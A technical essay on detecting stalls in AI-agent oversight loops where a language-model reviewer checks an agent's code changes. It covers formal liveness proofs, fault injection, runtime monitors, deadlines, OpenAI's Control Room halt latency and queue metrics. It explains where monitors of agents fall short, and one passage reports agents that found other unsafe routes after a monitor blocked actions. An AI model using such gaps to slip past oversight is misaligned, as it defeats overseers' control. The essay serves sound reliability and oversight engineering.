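The proof also assumes that the agent eventually either fixes an objection or resubmits. An agent could instead edit the same file forever, so its editing needs a separate limit. The proof guarantees that the loop ends but doesn't limit how long it takes, since the reviewer could raise 5,000 objections in one round. If the team also allows at most ten objections per return, the agent has at most 30 to fix.

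### Proving progress despite crashes

Proving progress for production software takes far more work. Sun and colleagues built Anvil, a framework for writing Kubernetes controllers together with a machine-checked proof that each one eventually reaches the desired state and stays there. This is difficult because the proof has to start from every state that a crash could leave behind. A proof that starts only from a clean system would miss the bug in the ZooKeeper controller that never creates its configuration after a badly timed crash.

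The proof assumes that crashes and failed requests eventually stop, but it allows any number of them before then. A proof that allowed only one crash would have had little relevance to real clusters. To express the assumption that faults stop, the model includes an action that permanently switches off each type of fault, and a weak fairness assumption that this action eventually happens.

The proof then has two lemmas. The first is that the surroundings eventually become stable, meaning that faults stop, other controllers stop interfering and the desired state stops changing. The second is that, in stable surroundings, the controller reaches the desired state from any starting state.

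The lemma about stability has to cover the case where a controller sends a request, crashes and restarts with a new description of the desired state while the old request is still travelling through the network. The old request can then undo the new work, so Sun and colleagues had to prove that all such requests eventually clear. An oversight loop has the same problem if a review of version 3 arrives after the agent has submitted version 4.

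The other lemma shows in three stages that the controller's current attempt ends, a new attempt begins, and the new attempt reaches the desired state. Every new attempt starts from the same point in the code, so the proof doesn't need a separate argument for each half-finished job.

Each small step in these arguments follows the same rule. To prove the step "start the review", for example, the refund team would have to show that a submitted change stays submitted until its review starts, that the review can start at any time while the change waits, and that starting it puts the change in review. Weak fairness then guarantees that the review starts. If the agent can withdraw a change by pushing a new version, the change no longer stays submitted and the proof fails. Sun and colleagues chain such steps to reach the final result.

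They verified controllers for ZooKeeper, the message broker RabbitMQ and the logging service FluentBit. The proofs are 4.5 to 7.4 times as long as the code, with about 24,000 lines of proof for 3,900 lines of controller code. Building and verifying each controller took around two and a half person-months, and a laptop can check any of the proofs in under three minutes.

Writing the proofs exposed stalls in two controllers. The RabbitMQ controller had inherited a naming rule from the official controller that could give two clusters' network services the same name. When that happened, it kept switching the shared object between the two clusters' descriptions, so neither cluster could settle. The ZooKeeper controller kept trying to update a field that Kubernetes does not allow anyone to change, so it never finished. It also had a crash bug similar to one that extensive fault testing had missed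 in the widely used controller it was modelled on.

Later testing still found a bug in the verified ZooKeeper controller. The proof was valid, but it relied on a hand-written description of ZooKeeper's interface that left out certain misconfigurations. In an oversight loop, the reviewing model would be the hardest part to describe correctly.

### Injecting faults on purpose

Few teams can produce proofs on this scale, but tests can trigger many of the failures that these proofs rule out. *Automatic Reliability Testing for Cluster Management Controllers* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced Sieve, a tool that automates such tests. Sieve first runs a controller without faults and records every change to the cluster. It then repeats the run many times, injecting a fault at a chosen moment in each. It may crash the controller halfway through a job, show it an out-of-date view of the cluster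 or hide a change from it. Sieve then compares each result with the fault-free run.

Sieve found 46 new bugs in ten popular controllers. Developers had confirmed 35 and fixed 22 when the paper appeared. About 3.5% of its alarms were false, and testing a controller took at most seven hours on 11 machines. One bug appeared only if the controller crashed within a window of about 0.7 milliseconds in a 440-second test. Random crashes would almost never hit that window, but Sieve hit it every time because it injects the crash right after a particular change to the cluster.

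Comparing the runs revealed 45 of the 46 bugs, while searching the logs for errors revealed only five. Comparing only the final states would have missed a bug in which a controller wrongly deleted the component that routes users' requests and later recreated it, leaving the cluster looking normal. Sieve caught this by counting operations, since the faulty run had two creations and a deletion while the normal run had one creation. The same count would expose a reviewer that approves a change, withdraws the approval and approves it again. Sieve flags a controller as hung when it exceeds a time limit, ten minutes by default, which doesn't prove that the controller would have hung forever.

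The refund team could test its loop in the same way. It might crash the reviewer after the reviewer records a verdict but before the agent receives that verdict, give the reviewer the previous version of a change, or drop the message that a new version has arrived. In each case, the team would check whether the change still gets a decision.

*Who Watches the Watchers?* (Gu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study of failures that tools like Sieve don't cover. It analysed 412 failures of 13 Kubernetes operators, which are controllers that each manage a particular application. Just over half of the failures (215) arose where the operator interacts with something else, and 42% of those involved the application it manages. In one, the operator tried to promote a database copy that was still starting up and never retried when the promotion failed. A testing tool aimed at these interactions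 found 86 new bugs in six operators, and developers have confirmed 53 of them and fixed 28. In an oversight loop, the comparable interactions are between the reviewer, the agent and the test system, where many of the LoopSkill runs also failed.

Red Hat Developer's *Testing operator reconciliation with operator chaos* (2026) describes a tool called operator-chaos. Developers write a file that lists what their operator manages and what "healthy" looks like, and the tool uses it to choose meaningful faults. One test deletes the record of which copy of the operator is the leader and checks whether the operator recovers. *Garen* (2026) removes a cause of the bugs by making each round of a controller's updates all-or-nothing, so a crash can't leave a job half done. This resolved 18 previously unresolved bugs and added less than 3% to response times.

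### Scanning agent code for missing limits

Spin and Anvil both require someone to write a model. *When Agents Do Not Stop* presents IAL-Scan, which looks for unbounded loops directly in the code of AI agents. Searching for the word "while" can miss these loops, because agent code often has no visible loop. A developer may connect two agents so that each reply triggers the other, or register a tool that the framework (the library that runs the agent) calls later.

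IAL-Scan has built-in descriptions of how eight common frameworks behave. It uses them to translate each project into a standard list of facts, including model calls, tool calls, additions to stored messages, exits and limits. From these facts it builds a graph of which steps can lead to which others, then finds groups of steps that can all lead back to one another. It keeps a group if normal use can reach it and each pass through it does something costly or adds to the stored state.

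The last check is whether a limit covers the path that repeats. For example, limiting a coding agent to ten turns per call doesn't stop an evaluator from calling it again and again. IAL-Scan also doesn't accept an exit as a limit if the exit depends on what the language model writes. One confirmed case was in an assistant published by NVIDIA. Whenever the language model gave an empty answer, the code added the message "Respond with a real output." and tried again, with no limit on attempts, time or length.

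Across 6,549 repositories, the code analysis produced 340 candidates, which a language model filtered to 74. Human reviewers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The other six had limits, but in places that were hard to trace, such as a framework's default settings. The most common patterns were unlimited retries (17), unlimited tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no turn limit (14). Five cases involved runners, delegation or feedback from an evaluator, which is the pattern closest to an oversight loop.

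The filter was less reliable than the rest of the tool. When the researchers reran it twice on the same candidates, it kept only 64 of the confirmed cases the first time and 60 the second. They also checked the alerts of two simpler methods on 264 of the projects and found seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed. The number it missed elsewhere is unknown.

IAL-Scan deliberately excludes stalls where the agent keeps producing different text without getting closer to finishing and nothing in the code reveals the problem. The refund livelock is one example. If the team's code allowed 1,000 rounds, the scan would count the loop as covered, and the reviewer could use all 1,000 on helper functions. The scan also doesn't check whether reaching a limit leads to an escalation or just ends the run with the change undecided.

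### What changes with a language model inside

Spin detects a cycle when the system returns to exactly the same state. The state of a language-model reviewer includes the text of the change, the reviewer's earlier objections and the agent's replies. This text grows every round, so the refund loop never repeats a state even though it is stuck.

The team can leave the text out of the model and keep only the six states and the counter. This is safe as long as the simplified loop allows every step the real one can take, because any endless path in the real loop will then appear in the simplified one too. The simplification produces some false alarms, since the simplified reviewer can return any change, however good. The cap on rounds must also be in ordinary code. The reviewer may ignore an instruction in its prompt to stop after three rounds, so that instruction doesn't remove any path from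 the model.

Spin's exact comparison of states was often slow even for Liu and colleagues' controllers, so they raised an alarm when a few key variables went through the same changes three times in a row. They accepted that some of these loops might not be endless. This shortcut might also work for text.

Anvil's assumption that faults eventually stop is harder to replace. A language model keeps producing some malformed verdicts and invented objections for as long as it runs. *KUBEDIRECT* (2026), a faster way for Kubernetes controllers to communicate, relies on a weaker assumption. Connections may keep failing forever, as long as all of them repeatedly work at the same time for long enough to complete one round of messages.

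That is plausible for messages that take milliseconds, but a long review needs a longer stretch without faults. Suppose each step of a review has an independent 2% chance of a fault that forces the reviewer to start again. A review of 20 steps succeeds at the first attempt 67% of the time. A review of 200 steps does so only 1.8% of the time and needs about 57 attempts on average. Saving each completed step would avoid most of the repeated work, because a fault would then set the reviewer back only one step.

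Randomness also complicates fault testing. Sieve ignores details that vary between normal runs, such as timestamps, but two normal reviews of the same change may reach different verdicts. The team would have to run each test many times with and without the fault, then compare how often the change gets a decision and after how many rounds.

### Progress with probability one

Model checking like Spin's treats a return as either possible or impossible. Without a cap, a reviewer that decides nine changes in ten at each round gets the same bad report as one that never decides anything. A weaker requirement, progress with probability one, distinguishes the two because it requires only that the probability of an eventual decision is 100%. Endless runs may still exist in the model, but their total probability is zero, like that of a fair coin never landing heads.

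Every change will eventually be decided, with probability 1, if each review has at least a fixed chance ε > 0 of ending in a decision, whatever has happened before. The probability that a change is still undecided after *n* reviews is then at most (1 − ε)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero, and the average number of reviews is at most 1/ε. With ε at 10%, up to 35% of changes could be undecided after ten reviews, but fewer than 1% after 44. This only holds if reviews keep happening, so the team still needs weak fairness for the step that starts them.

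It isn't enough for every review to have *some* chance of success. Suppose the chance of a decision is 1/4 in the first review, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on. Multiplying the chances of failure gives

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × … = 1/2

so half of all changes never get a decision. A reviewer's chances could shrink like this if each round of explanations gives it more text to criticise, as happened in Song's pilot runs.

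The minimum also has to hold for every change, not just on average. A reviewer that decides 90% of changes immediately and never decides the rest has a high average, but it doesn't make progress with probability one. The chance of a decision could be zero if a change's criteria contradict one another, or if the agent resubmits a change unaltered to a reviewer set to always produce the same output from the same input.

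Assuming a minimum chance of a decision is therefore dangerous in the same way as assuming fairness for the verdict. Tests can estimate the chance for the changes the team tried, with one version of the language model. They can't establish a minimum for every change and every history, and the estimate may no longer apply after the provider updates the model.

Even a genuine minimum may be too low to be useful. If ε is 1%, more than a third of changes could still be undecided after 100 reviews. A cap on returns doesn't depend on ε, and the team can use the probabilities to estimate how many changes it will send to the engineer. With three returns allowed, each change gets at most four reviews. If each review has a 50% chance of reaching a decision, about 6% of changes go to the engineer, or two of the agent's thirty. If the chance is 20%, about 41% do, or twelve of the thirty. Allowing nine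 returns would cut that to about three, but the hardest changes would then go through ten reviews before a person saw them.

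## Can a monitor tell a stuck loop from a slow one?

Checks before launch can miss whatever the team left out of its model, so the team also needs to check the loop while it runs. In runtime verification, a program called a monitor reads a system's log as it grows and checks it against a formula. The refund team could attach a monitor to its reviewer and give it the progress formula, `G(submitted_i → F resolved_i)`. That monitor would never raise an alarm, however long the reviewer kept returning changes.

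### Why no log can refute "eventually"

Suppose the team stops the log at noon on Friday, with thirty changes open and no decision since Tuesday. The reviewer could still decide all thirty that afternoon and every later change within an hour, which would make the progress formula true. The refund change could also wait forever, which would make it false. A log of any length leaves both possibilities open, because it can contain only finitely many open changes, and the reviewer could still decide them all. (If no change is open, the formula can still fail if the agent submits one more and nobody decides it.)

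Monitors of the usual kind therefore have three verdicts. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, defines the verdict as "true" if the observations so far establish that the property holds, "false" if they establish that it fails, and "?" otherwise. For the progress formula, the verdict is always "?". *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) proves this for nearly the same demand, that every request eventually gets an acknowledgement. Any record could still be followed by endless unanswered requests, which would violate the demand, or by endless acknowledgements, which would satisfy it.

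If decisions are final, a monitor that watches only the refund change can return "true" once the reviewer approves or rejects it, but it can never return "false". A monitor that watches the whole loop cannot return even "true", because the agent may always submit another change.

*Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) shows that a monitor can still check part of a property that it can't check in full. Suppose the team gives one monitor the combined requirement that no change goes live before approval and that every change is eventually resolved. The monitor can return "false" as soon as an unapproved change goes live. But a year without a "false" is evidence only about unapproved changes, and the reviewer could have been stuck the whole time.

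Some monitors divide the "?" into "presumably true" and "presumably false", as *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes. For the refund loop, the verdict would be "presumably false" whenever at least one change is open. This doesn't distinguish a slow loop from a stuck one either. A healthy loop that decides 1,000 changes a day, with an average wait of ten minutes, has about seven changes open on average, so its monitor would show "presumably false" nearly all the time.

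A more informative method is to rewrite the formula after each observation, as *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) does for language models, so that it lists what the system still has to do. With changes 17 and 23 open, the team's formula becomes

`F resolved_17 ∧ F resolved_23 ∧ G(submitted_i → F resolved_i)`

A decision on change 17 removes the first term. The verdict is still "?", but an engineer can see from the remaining terms which changes are open. If the monitor also records when each term appeared, the engineer can see how long each change has been open.

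### Adding a deadline

The usual remedy is to replace "eventually" with "within time *T*":

`G(submitted_i → F≤T resolved_i)`

Here `F≤T p` means that *p* holds now or at some point within the next *T*. The time limit makes the requirement a safety property. If *T* is four hours and the agent submits the refund change at 9:00, the formula is false once the log runs past 13:00 without a decision. The first submission sets the deadline, so returning the change doesn't extend it as long as the revision keeps the same number.

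The monitor can now answer "false" with certainty, but this only shows that a review missed its deadline, not that it is stuck. If a change is submitted at 9:00 and *T* is four hours, the change breaks the formula whether the reviewer would have approved it at 13:05 or never decided. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) studies how early a monitor for a timed property can reach a conclusive verdict, since querying it before then yields no information. In this example, the monitor can't answer "false" before 13:00, so *T* is both the longest review the team will tolerate and the shortest time in which it can detect a stall.

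A deadline can also be set in steps, such as ten reviews without a decision. A step limit works at any speed, but if the reviewer crashes, the count never reaches the limit. Ferrando (2026) notes in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that a limit of six observations counts only the observations that reach the monitor. Filtering routine entries out of the log therefore lengthens the deadline. A limit in minutes avoids both problems if the monitor checks the clock itself rather than waiting for a new log entry.

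### Deadlines that follow from the design

In November 2026 OpenAI published a commitment of this form. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. For every job *j*, that is

`G(halt_j → F≤35s stopped_j)`

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains why a stop can take up to 35 seconds to reach a job. A job needs authorisation each time it requests more output from a model, and a job marked as stopped fails that check, but a cache holds earlier authorisations for a while, which delays the stop. The design is fail-closed, so if Control Room breaks down, all such requests fail until it recovers.

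The 35 seconds start only after someone decides to intervene. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August on a separate rule that limits the time for that decision. OpenAI designed its monitoring tools to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they have to pause the training run. An alert that staff discuss without reaching a conclusion should therefore end in a pause. Neither limit covers the time before the tools detect anything.

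The refund team could derive its own *T* in the same way by enforcing a limit on every step. With three returns allowed, a change goes through at most four reviews and three revisions before it reaches the engineer. Suppose the software allows 30 minutes for each review and an hour for each revision, including time in the queue, and moves the change on when the time runs out. If it also rejects any change that the engineer hasn't decided within eight hours, every change gets a decision within 2 + 3 + 8 = 13 hours. A missed deadline proves that something is broken only when every step has an enforced limit like this. If a change is still open after 13 hours, one of the limits must have failed.

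### Should the requirement contain a number?

Proofs usually leave *T* out. The formula that Sun and colleagues proved for cloud controllers sets no limit on how long a controller may take, so the same formula can fit every system, whether its tests take a minute or a day. A proof that the refund reviewer decides within four hours would need facts about processor speed, network delays and the model provider's response times, and it would stop applying whenever one of them changed.

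Operators need a deadline, *T*, because a reviewer can take any amount of time to finish each change and still satisfy the unbounded formula. The disagreement is mostly about when to use each version. A cycle without progress is a fault at any speed, so the unbounded formula is better for checking a design. Once the loop is running, only the version with a deadline is useful. It makes sense to keep *T* in the loop's settings, where the team can change it without redoing the proof.

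Network engineers have long faced the same difficulty. A computer that stops answering may have crashed or slowed down, or the network may have delayed its reply. If delays have no upper limit, no amount of waiting can distinguish these cases. Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg, who set out the theory of failure detectors in 1996, judged a detector by its completeness, meaning that it eventually suspects every crashed process, and its accuracy, meaning that it doesn't suspect working ones. A shorter timeout detects crashes sooner but produces more false suspicions. The gaming platform's manager made this kind of error when it put overloaded machines to sleep because their heartbeats were late.

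A standard compromise is to lengthen the timeout each time the monitor wrongly flags a slow process as stuck. If delays have an upper limit, even an unknown one, the timeout eventually exceeds it and the false alarms stop. An oversight team using this method should cap the timeout, because otherwise a reviewer that gradually slows down will keep raising it. The team also has to apply the timeout to decisions rather than heartbeats, since a reviewer in livelock still sends heartbeats on schedule.

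### Choosing *T* from past records

Without an enforced limit on every step, the team has to choose *T* from experience. Suppose a healthy loop completes 1,000 reviews a day, and the time from submission to decision follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes. The chance that a change takes longer than *T* minutes is then e^(−*T*/10), which gives 1,000 × e^(−*T*/10) false alarms a day. Suppose also that one change in 10,000 gets stuck, or about one every ten days.

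| *T* | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 50 | 0.2% |
| 60 minutes | 2.5 | 4% |
| 90 minutes | 0.12 | 45% |
| 120 minutes | 0.006 | 94% |

Raising *T* from 30 to 90 minutes cuts false alarms about 400-fold, but the team learns of each stuck change an hour later. If there are *N* reviews a day with a mean length of *m* minutes, setting *T* = *m* × ln(*N*/*a*) gives *a* false alarms a day. For this loop, one false alarm a week requires a *T* of about 89 minutes, and one a year requires about 128. If the number of reviews doubles, *T* has to rise by only seven minutes to keep the same false-alarm rate.

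Returned work takes longer to reach a decision. If each review has a 50% chance of ending in a decision and the agent resubmits at once, the time to a decision is still exponentially distributed, but its mean is 20 minutes. A *T* of 60 minutes would then produce 50 false alarms per 1,000 changes instead of 2.5. The team should therefore base *T* on the time from first submission to final decision, because basing it on the length of a single review will make it too short.

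Exponentially distributed times have no upper limit, so lengthening the timeout after each false alarm never eliminates false alarms, but it quickly makes them less frequent. If the timeout starts at 30 minutes and grows by ten minutes after each false alarm, this loop would have about six false alarms in its first five days, then go about eight days on average before the next.

### When a few reviews take very long

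Real review times probably have a longer tail than this. Most changes may take minutes, while a few wait for a slow test suite or an engineer on holiday. If the mean is still 10 minutes but the chance of exceeding *T* minutes is 1/(1 + *T*/10)², deadlines of 30, 60 and 90 minutes give about 63, 20 and 10 false alarms a day. To get down to 0.12 a day, the team would need a deadline of nearly 15 hours.

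A long wait is also weaker evidence of a stall when decision times have a long tail. After a change has been open for 90 minutes, its expected further wait is 100 minutes with the long tail, compared with ten minutes if times are exponential, the same as when it was new. With the long tail, the longer a slow change has waited, the longer it is likely to keep waiting, so it looks increasingly like a stuck one.

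The tail is also hard to measure. Even in the exponential case, only about four of a month's 30,000 reviews would take over 90 minutes, so the team would have few examples to base its deadline on.

Some of the tail comes from mixing different kinds of work. Suppose 990 of the daily changes follow the original exponential pattern and the other ten are escalated to an engineer, whose times are also exponential but average eight hours. With *T* at 90 minutes, the ten escalated changes cause about eight false alarms a day and the other 990 cause 0.12. Giving escalated changes their own, longer deadline removes nearly all of these false alarms without delaying alarms for the other changes.

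A stall of the whole loop is much easier to detect than a stall of one change. If 1,000 decisions a day arrive at random, the average gap between them is under a minute and a half, and a gap of 15 minutes happens by chance only about once a month. An alarm for such gaps can check the formula `G F≤15min decided`. If the refund reviewer had been deciding changes at this rate, the alarm would have gone off on Tuesday, 15 minutes after the last decision. The team would still need a deadline for each change, because this alarm misses a single stuck change. The alarm would also go off on quiet nights unless the team suspended it when no changes were open.

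### What monitors for AI agents check

Most rules in several runtime monitors for AI agents published in 2025 and 2026 require one thing to happen before another. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025) describes Agent-C, which checks each tool call an agent proposes against rules such as "identify the user before showing an order". If a call breaks a rule, the agent generates another, up to a retry limit. On retail and airline customer-service tasks, Agent-C raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance from 77.4% to 100%. The agent completed 75.2% of tasks within the rules, up from 71.8%, so it still failed about a quarter of them despite perfect compliance. An agent that makes no further calls can't break an ordering rule, so a stall doesn't count as a violation.

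*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor that handles both data and time limits. Each of the paper's five general rules requires an approval, or something equivalent, before a risky action such as a deletion or payment. The rules flagged 71.8% of the 483 attack sequences in one benchmark and 70.1% of the successful attacks in another, but also flagged 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. At that rate, a company with 1,000 harmless runs a day would get nearly 300 false alarms a day.

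Two other monitors flagged exactly the same sequences in the first benchmark, which suggests that the software worked as intended. Kekatos and colleagues blame the recordings, which rarely include approvals and never include timestamps. This also makes the recordings useless for testing a deadline on decisions. The study includes some timed rules, such as one requiring consent from the past 24 hours. These rules limit how old an approval may be, but an agent could still wait for one indefinitely.

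*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a related framework for military staff work. The framework covers where data may reside, the meaning of text, and the order and time windows of actions. Time windows could in principle express a deadline for a decision.

Rules that only look backwards could also enforce a deadline. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, describes TemporalGuard, which treats a conversation with a language model as a trace and checks safety rules about its past. The survey notes that "a drift alarm fires within k steps" fits this kind of logic. The refund team could rephrase its own deadline as a rule that no submitted change has waited more than *k* steps for a decision. The logic can't express a limit on the rate of false alarms over a rolling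 period, because it can't do the arithmetic. The team would therefore need another tool to find out whether its deadline was sensible.

ContrAgent comes closest to specifying progress. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) shows that it can express `G(trigger → F response)`, meaning that every trigger is eventually followed by a response, which is the form of the team's progress formula. The rule stays "active" while a response is outstanding and becomes "fail" only if the session ends without one. This works for recorded sessions, but an oversight loop runs for as long as its agent does, so its session may never end. In live use, ContrAgent blocks an action only if the action permanently breaks a rule, and waiting never permanently breaks this one. ContrAgent can also count tool calls, so a team could limit the number of reviews without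 a decision. On four benchmarks, it was competitive with language models acting as judges and took far less time per call, but those results don't measure how well it detects stalls.

Ferrando's system, AgenticRV, connects different monitors to the same agent and gives each monitor a deadline for its verdict. If the verdict is late or inconclusive, the system either permits or blocks the action, depending on the settings. An agent could stall if a team made the progress formula a mandatory check and chose to block on inconclusive verdicts. That formula's verdict is always inconclusive ("?"), so the system would block every action. Ferrando describes a similar problem with a monitor that records one unapproved request as a permanent violation. Under a policy that blocks all violations, it rejects every later request, even approved ones. The remedy is to judge each new request on the relevant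 history and keep the old violation in a separate audit record.

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) define the problem of checking agents' plans entirely in terms of safety properties over finite traces. They rate runtime monitoring as the most mature way to enforce such properties, although its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches. In one study they reviewed, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Nobody has replicated that result, and it isn't evidence that the agents were stuck, but it does show that a count of blocked actions is a poor measure of whether the work gets done. Dantas and colleagues prefer to count only tasks completed both correctly and safely, so a monitor that blocked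 every action would score zero.

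## What should count as progress?

A deadline shows the refund team that a change is late. To see a stall coming and identify its type, the team also needs a progress metric, a measurement that changes only when required work has been done. The team's figure of 40 reviews an hour is not a progress metric, because it counts reviews that end in another return as well as those that end in a decision.

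### From heartbeats to correct decisions

The table lists five signals that a team might put on a dashboard, with the ones that prove least at the top.

| Signal | What it proves | Stalls it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats from the reviewing process | The process hasn't crashed | Deadlock, livelock and starvation |
| Steps taken (model calls, log entries, tokens) | Something is running | Any livelock, including a reviewer that repeats its own reasoning and never reaches a verdict |
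| Reviews finished | The reviewer reaches verdicts | Endless returns, as in the refund example |
| Distinct changes resolved | Changes get final decisions | One change that starves or circulates while others get through |
| Resolved changes later found to be correctly decided | The decisions are right | The same single stuck change, and any stall since the last check |

Each resolved change must count only once. Otherwise, a reviewer that keeps withdrawing and renewing one approval gets credit each time. The last signal guards against a reviewer that approves or rejects everything.

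Stronger evidence of progress takes longer to arrive. A missing heartbeat reveals a crash within seconds, but a wrong approval may not cause a refund to fail until weeks later. Weak signals such as heartbeats are therefore still worth keeping for the failures they catch.

### Seventy-five reviews an hour and a growing backlog

Unresolved changes can accumulate even when the dashboard shows more reviews than submissions and the loop seems to have spare capacity. Suppose agents submit 60 changes an hour and reviewers make 75 passes an hour, where a pass is one review of one change. If a third of the passes end in a return, only 50 end in a decision, so the number of unresolved changes grows by 10 an hour, or 80 in an eight-hour day. Each change needs 1.5 passes on average, so keeping up would take 90 passes an hour.

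In general, if each pass has a chance *r* of ending in a return, every change needs a first pass, a share *r* of changes needs a second, *r*² needs a third, and so on. The average number of passes is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

In practice, some changes are returned more often than others, but the formula still gives the number of passes per decision if *r* is the share of all passes that end in a return. With λ arrivals and capacity for μ passes an hour, the loop keeps up only while λ/(1 − *r*) is below μ, so *r* must stay below 1 − λ/μ. Here the limit is 1 − 60/75, or 20%.

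| Share of passes returned | Passes per decision | Decisions an hour | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 67.5 | Shrinks by 7.5 an hour |
| 20% | 1.25 | 60 | No slack |
| 33% | 1.5 | 50 | Grows by 10 an hour |
| 50% | 2 | 37.5 | Grows by 22.5 an hour |
| 90% | 10 | 7.5 | Grows by 52.5 an hour |

The dashboard shows 75 reviews an hour in every row. The refund livelock is the extreme case, at 100%, where no number of passes is enough.

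A few stuck changes can also overload a review loop that would otherwise keep up. If every other change needs only one pass, new arrivals take 60 of the 75 passes available each hour and leave 15 spare. Fifteen changes in livelock, each reviewed once an hour, use up the spare passes. With a sixteenth, the backlog grows and the other changes are delayed too.

### Little's law, and why averages hide stuck work

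Little's law links the size of a backlog to how long work stays in it. Wolff (2011), in *Little's Law and Related Results*, writes it as *L* = λ*W*, where *L* is the average number of customers in a system, λ the arrival rate and *W* the average time a customer waits. If 60 changes arrive per hour and each takes 20 minutes to get a decision, about 20 are open at a time.

The law can be used to check a dashboard's figures against each other. If 300 changes are usually open and 60 arrive an hour, the average should be five hours, so something is wrong if the dashboard gives 20 minutes. The law applies only to long-run averages, which a steadily growing backlog doesn't have. When the backlog is growing, the team can estimate the wait for a new change by dividing the backlog by the rate of decisions. After the eight-hour day above, 80 changes are waiting and reviewers decide 50 an hour, so a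 new change will wait roughly 96 minutes if they take changes in order.

The most likely reason for a mismatch is that the average covers only finished changes. For example, the healthy loop from the discussion of deadlines decides 1,000 changes a day in about ten minutes each. If one change in 10,000 gets stuck, ten stuck changes will have piled up after 100 days, more than the seven or so that are normally open. The average will still be ten minutes, because it never includes the stuck changes.

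The same average gets worse during a recovery. While the refund team's changes are stuck, the average gets no new data. When the team clears all thirty, each adds a wait of several days, so the graph looks worst on the day the stall ends. Tracking each day's submissions as a group avoids both problems, because a figure such as "60% of Tuesday's changes had a decision within four hours" includes the stuck changes in its total.

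### The age of the oldest change

The simplest way to catch a stuck change is to track the age of the oldest unresolved change. AWS's *Available CloudWatch metrics for Amazon SQS* lists the equivalent metric for SQS, a service that holds messages between programs until they are processed, and AWS recommends setting an alarm on it. In a healthy loop this age rises and falls, but once a change is stuck it keeps rising, however many other changes the reviewer decides. As with the deadline, the clock has to start at the first submission.

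Once one change gets stuck, however, the measure tracks only that change, and a second stuck change doesn't affect it. AWS's *Capturing problematic messages in Amazon SQS* warns of this kind of distortion from a "poison pill", a message that programs receive but can't process. It recommends moving the message to a separate "dead-letter queue" after a set number of failures. The equivalent in an oversight loop is to escalate the stuck change to a named engineer. The loop should then track the ages of escalated changes separately. It also helps to count the changes older than some limit.

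AWS suggests finding a poison pill by comparing the numbers of messages sent, received and deleted. For a reviewer, these roughly correspond to changes submitted, passes made and changes resolved. In the example above, they are 60, 75 and 50 an hour, and comparing them makes the problem obvious. The team should also record the number of passes made on each open change, because an average over finished changes would again leave out the refund change.

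Measuring the age of changes in the reviewer's queue misses those the reviewer has returned to the agent. Stream processing, in which software handles records continuously as they arrive, has a measure that also covers work still at earlier steps. *MillWheel* (2015), which describes a Google system, defines the low watermark at a processing step as the lowest timestamp of any unfinished message at that step or upstream of it.

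Suppose the agent first submitted the refund change at 9:00 on Tuesday and is now revising it, while the oldest change in the reviewer's queue arrived at 11:40. The queue's age counts from 11:40, but the low watermark is 9:00 and stays there until someone decides on the refund change. *Watermarks in Stream Processing Systems* (Akidau, Begoli and colleagues, 2021) lists providing a reliable signal of a pipeline's overall health as one use of watermarks.

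A watermark can be the same whether one change is stuck or thirty are, so it should be reported with the number of open changes. It also covers only work that the system has on record. MillWheel often has to estimate how much work is pending in outside systems, and one pipeline that analysed search queries dropped about 0.001% of records because they arrived after the watermark had passed their timestamps. If an agent's change never reaches the oversight loop, the loop has no timestamp for it and the watermark doesn't reflect it.

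### Measuring repetition

Queue measures can take hours to reveal a stall, while repeated actions may show up within minutes. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts an action as a loop only if it repeats an earlier tool call from the same run, with the same arguments and exactly the same result.

CodeGym is a set of coding problems that an agent solves through many tool calls. Qwen3-8B, a small model, looped in 29.0% of its CodeGym runs with its full history available and in 57.3% when software summarised the older steps to save space. Its runs with a loop failed 85% of the time, compared with 68% for runs without one. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% of runs with a loop and 12% of runs without one. Repetition is therefore a warning sign, but about half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's looping runs still succeeded, and most of Qwen3-8B's loop-free runs failed.

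A detector can also compare states instead of actions. *TIDE* (2026) treats a run as a path through the states of the agent's environment. Returning to an earlier state is a cycle, which may be harmless if the agent then tries something else. It becomes a loop if the agent immediately repeats the same cycle. The loop ratio is the share of all actions spent on these repeats. For example, an agent that visits states A, B, C, A, B, C, A and D in that order takes seven actions. Three of them repeat the first cycle, so the loop ratio is 3/7, or 43%.

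Software can make this comparison with little computation by storing a hash (a digest, like those LoopSkill uses) of each state. If the refund reviewer asks for a helper function and later asks for the lines to be moved back where they were, the hash of the code returns to an earlier value. zeptoclaw, a personal AI assistant, hashes the screen and raises an alert after three unchanged screens. The choice of what to include in the hash matters because a timestamp would make every state look new, while leaving out the test results could make a state in which the tests now pass look like one in which they failed.

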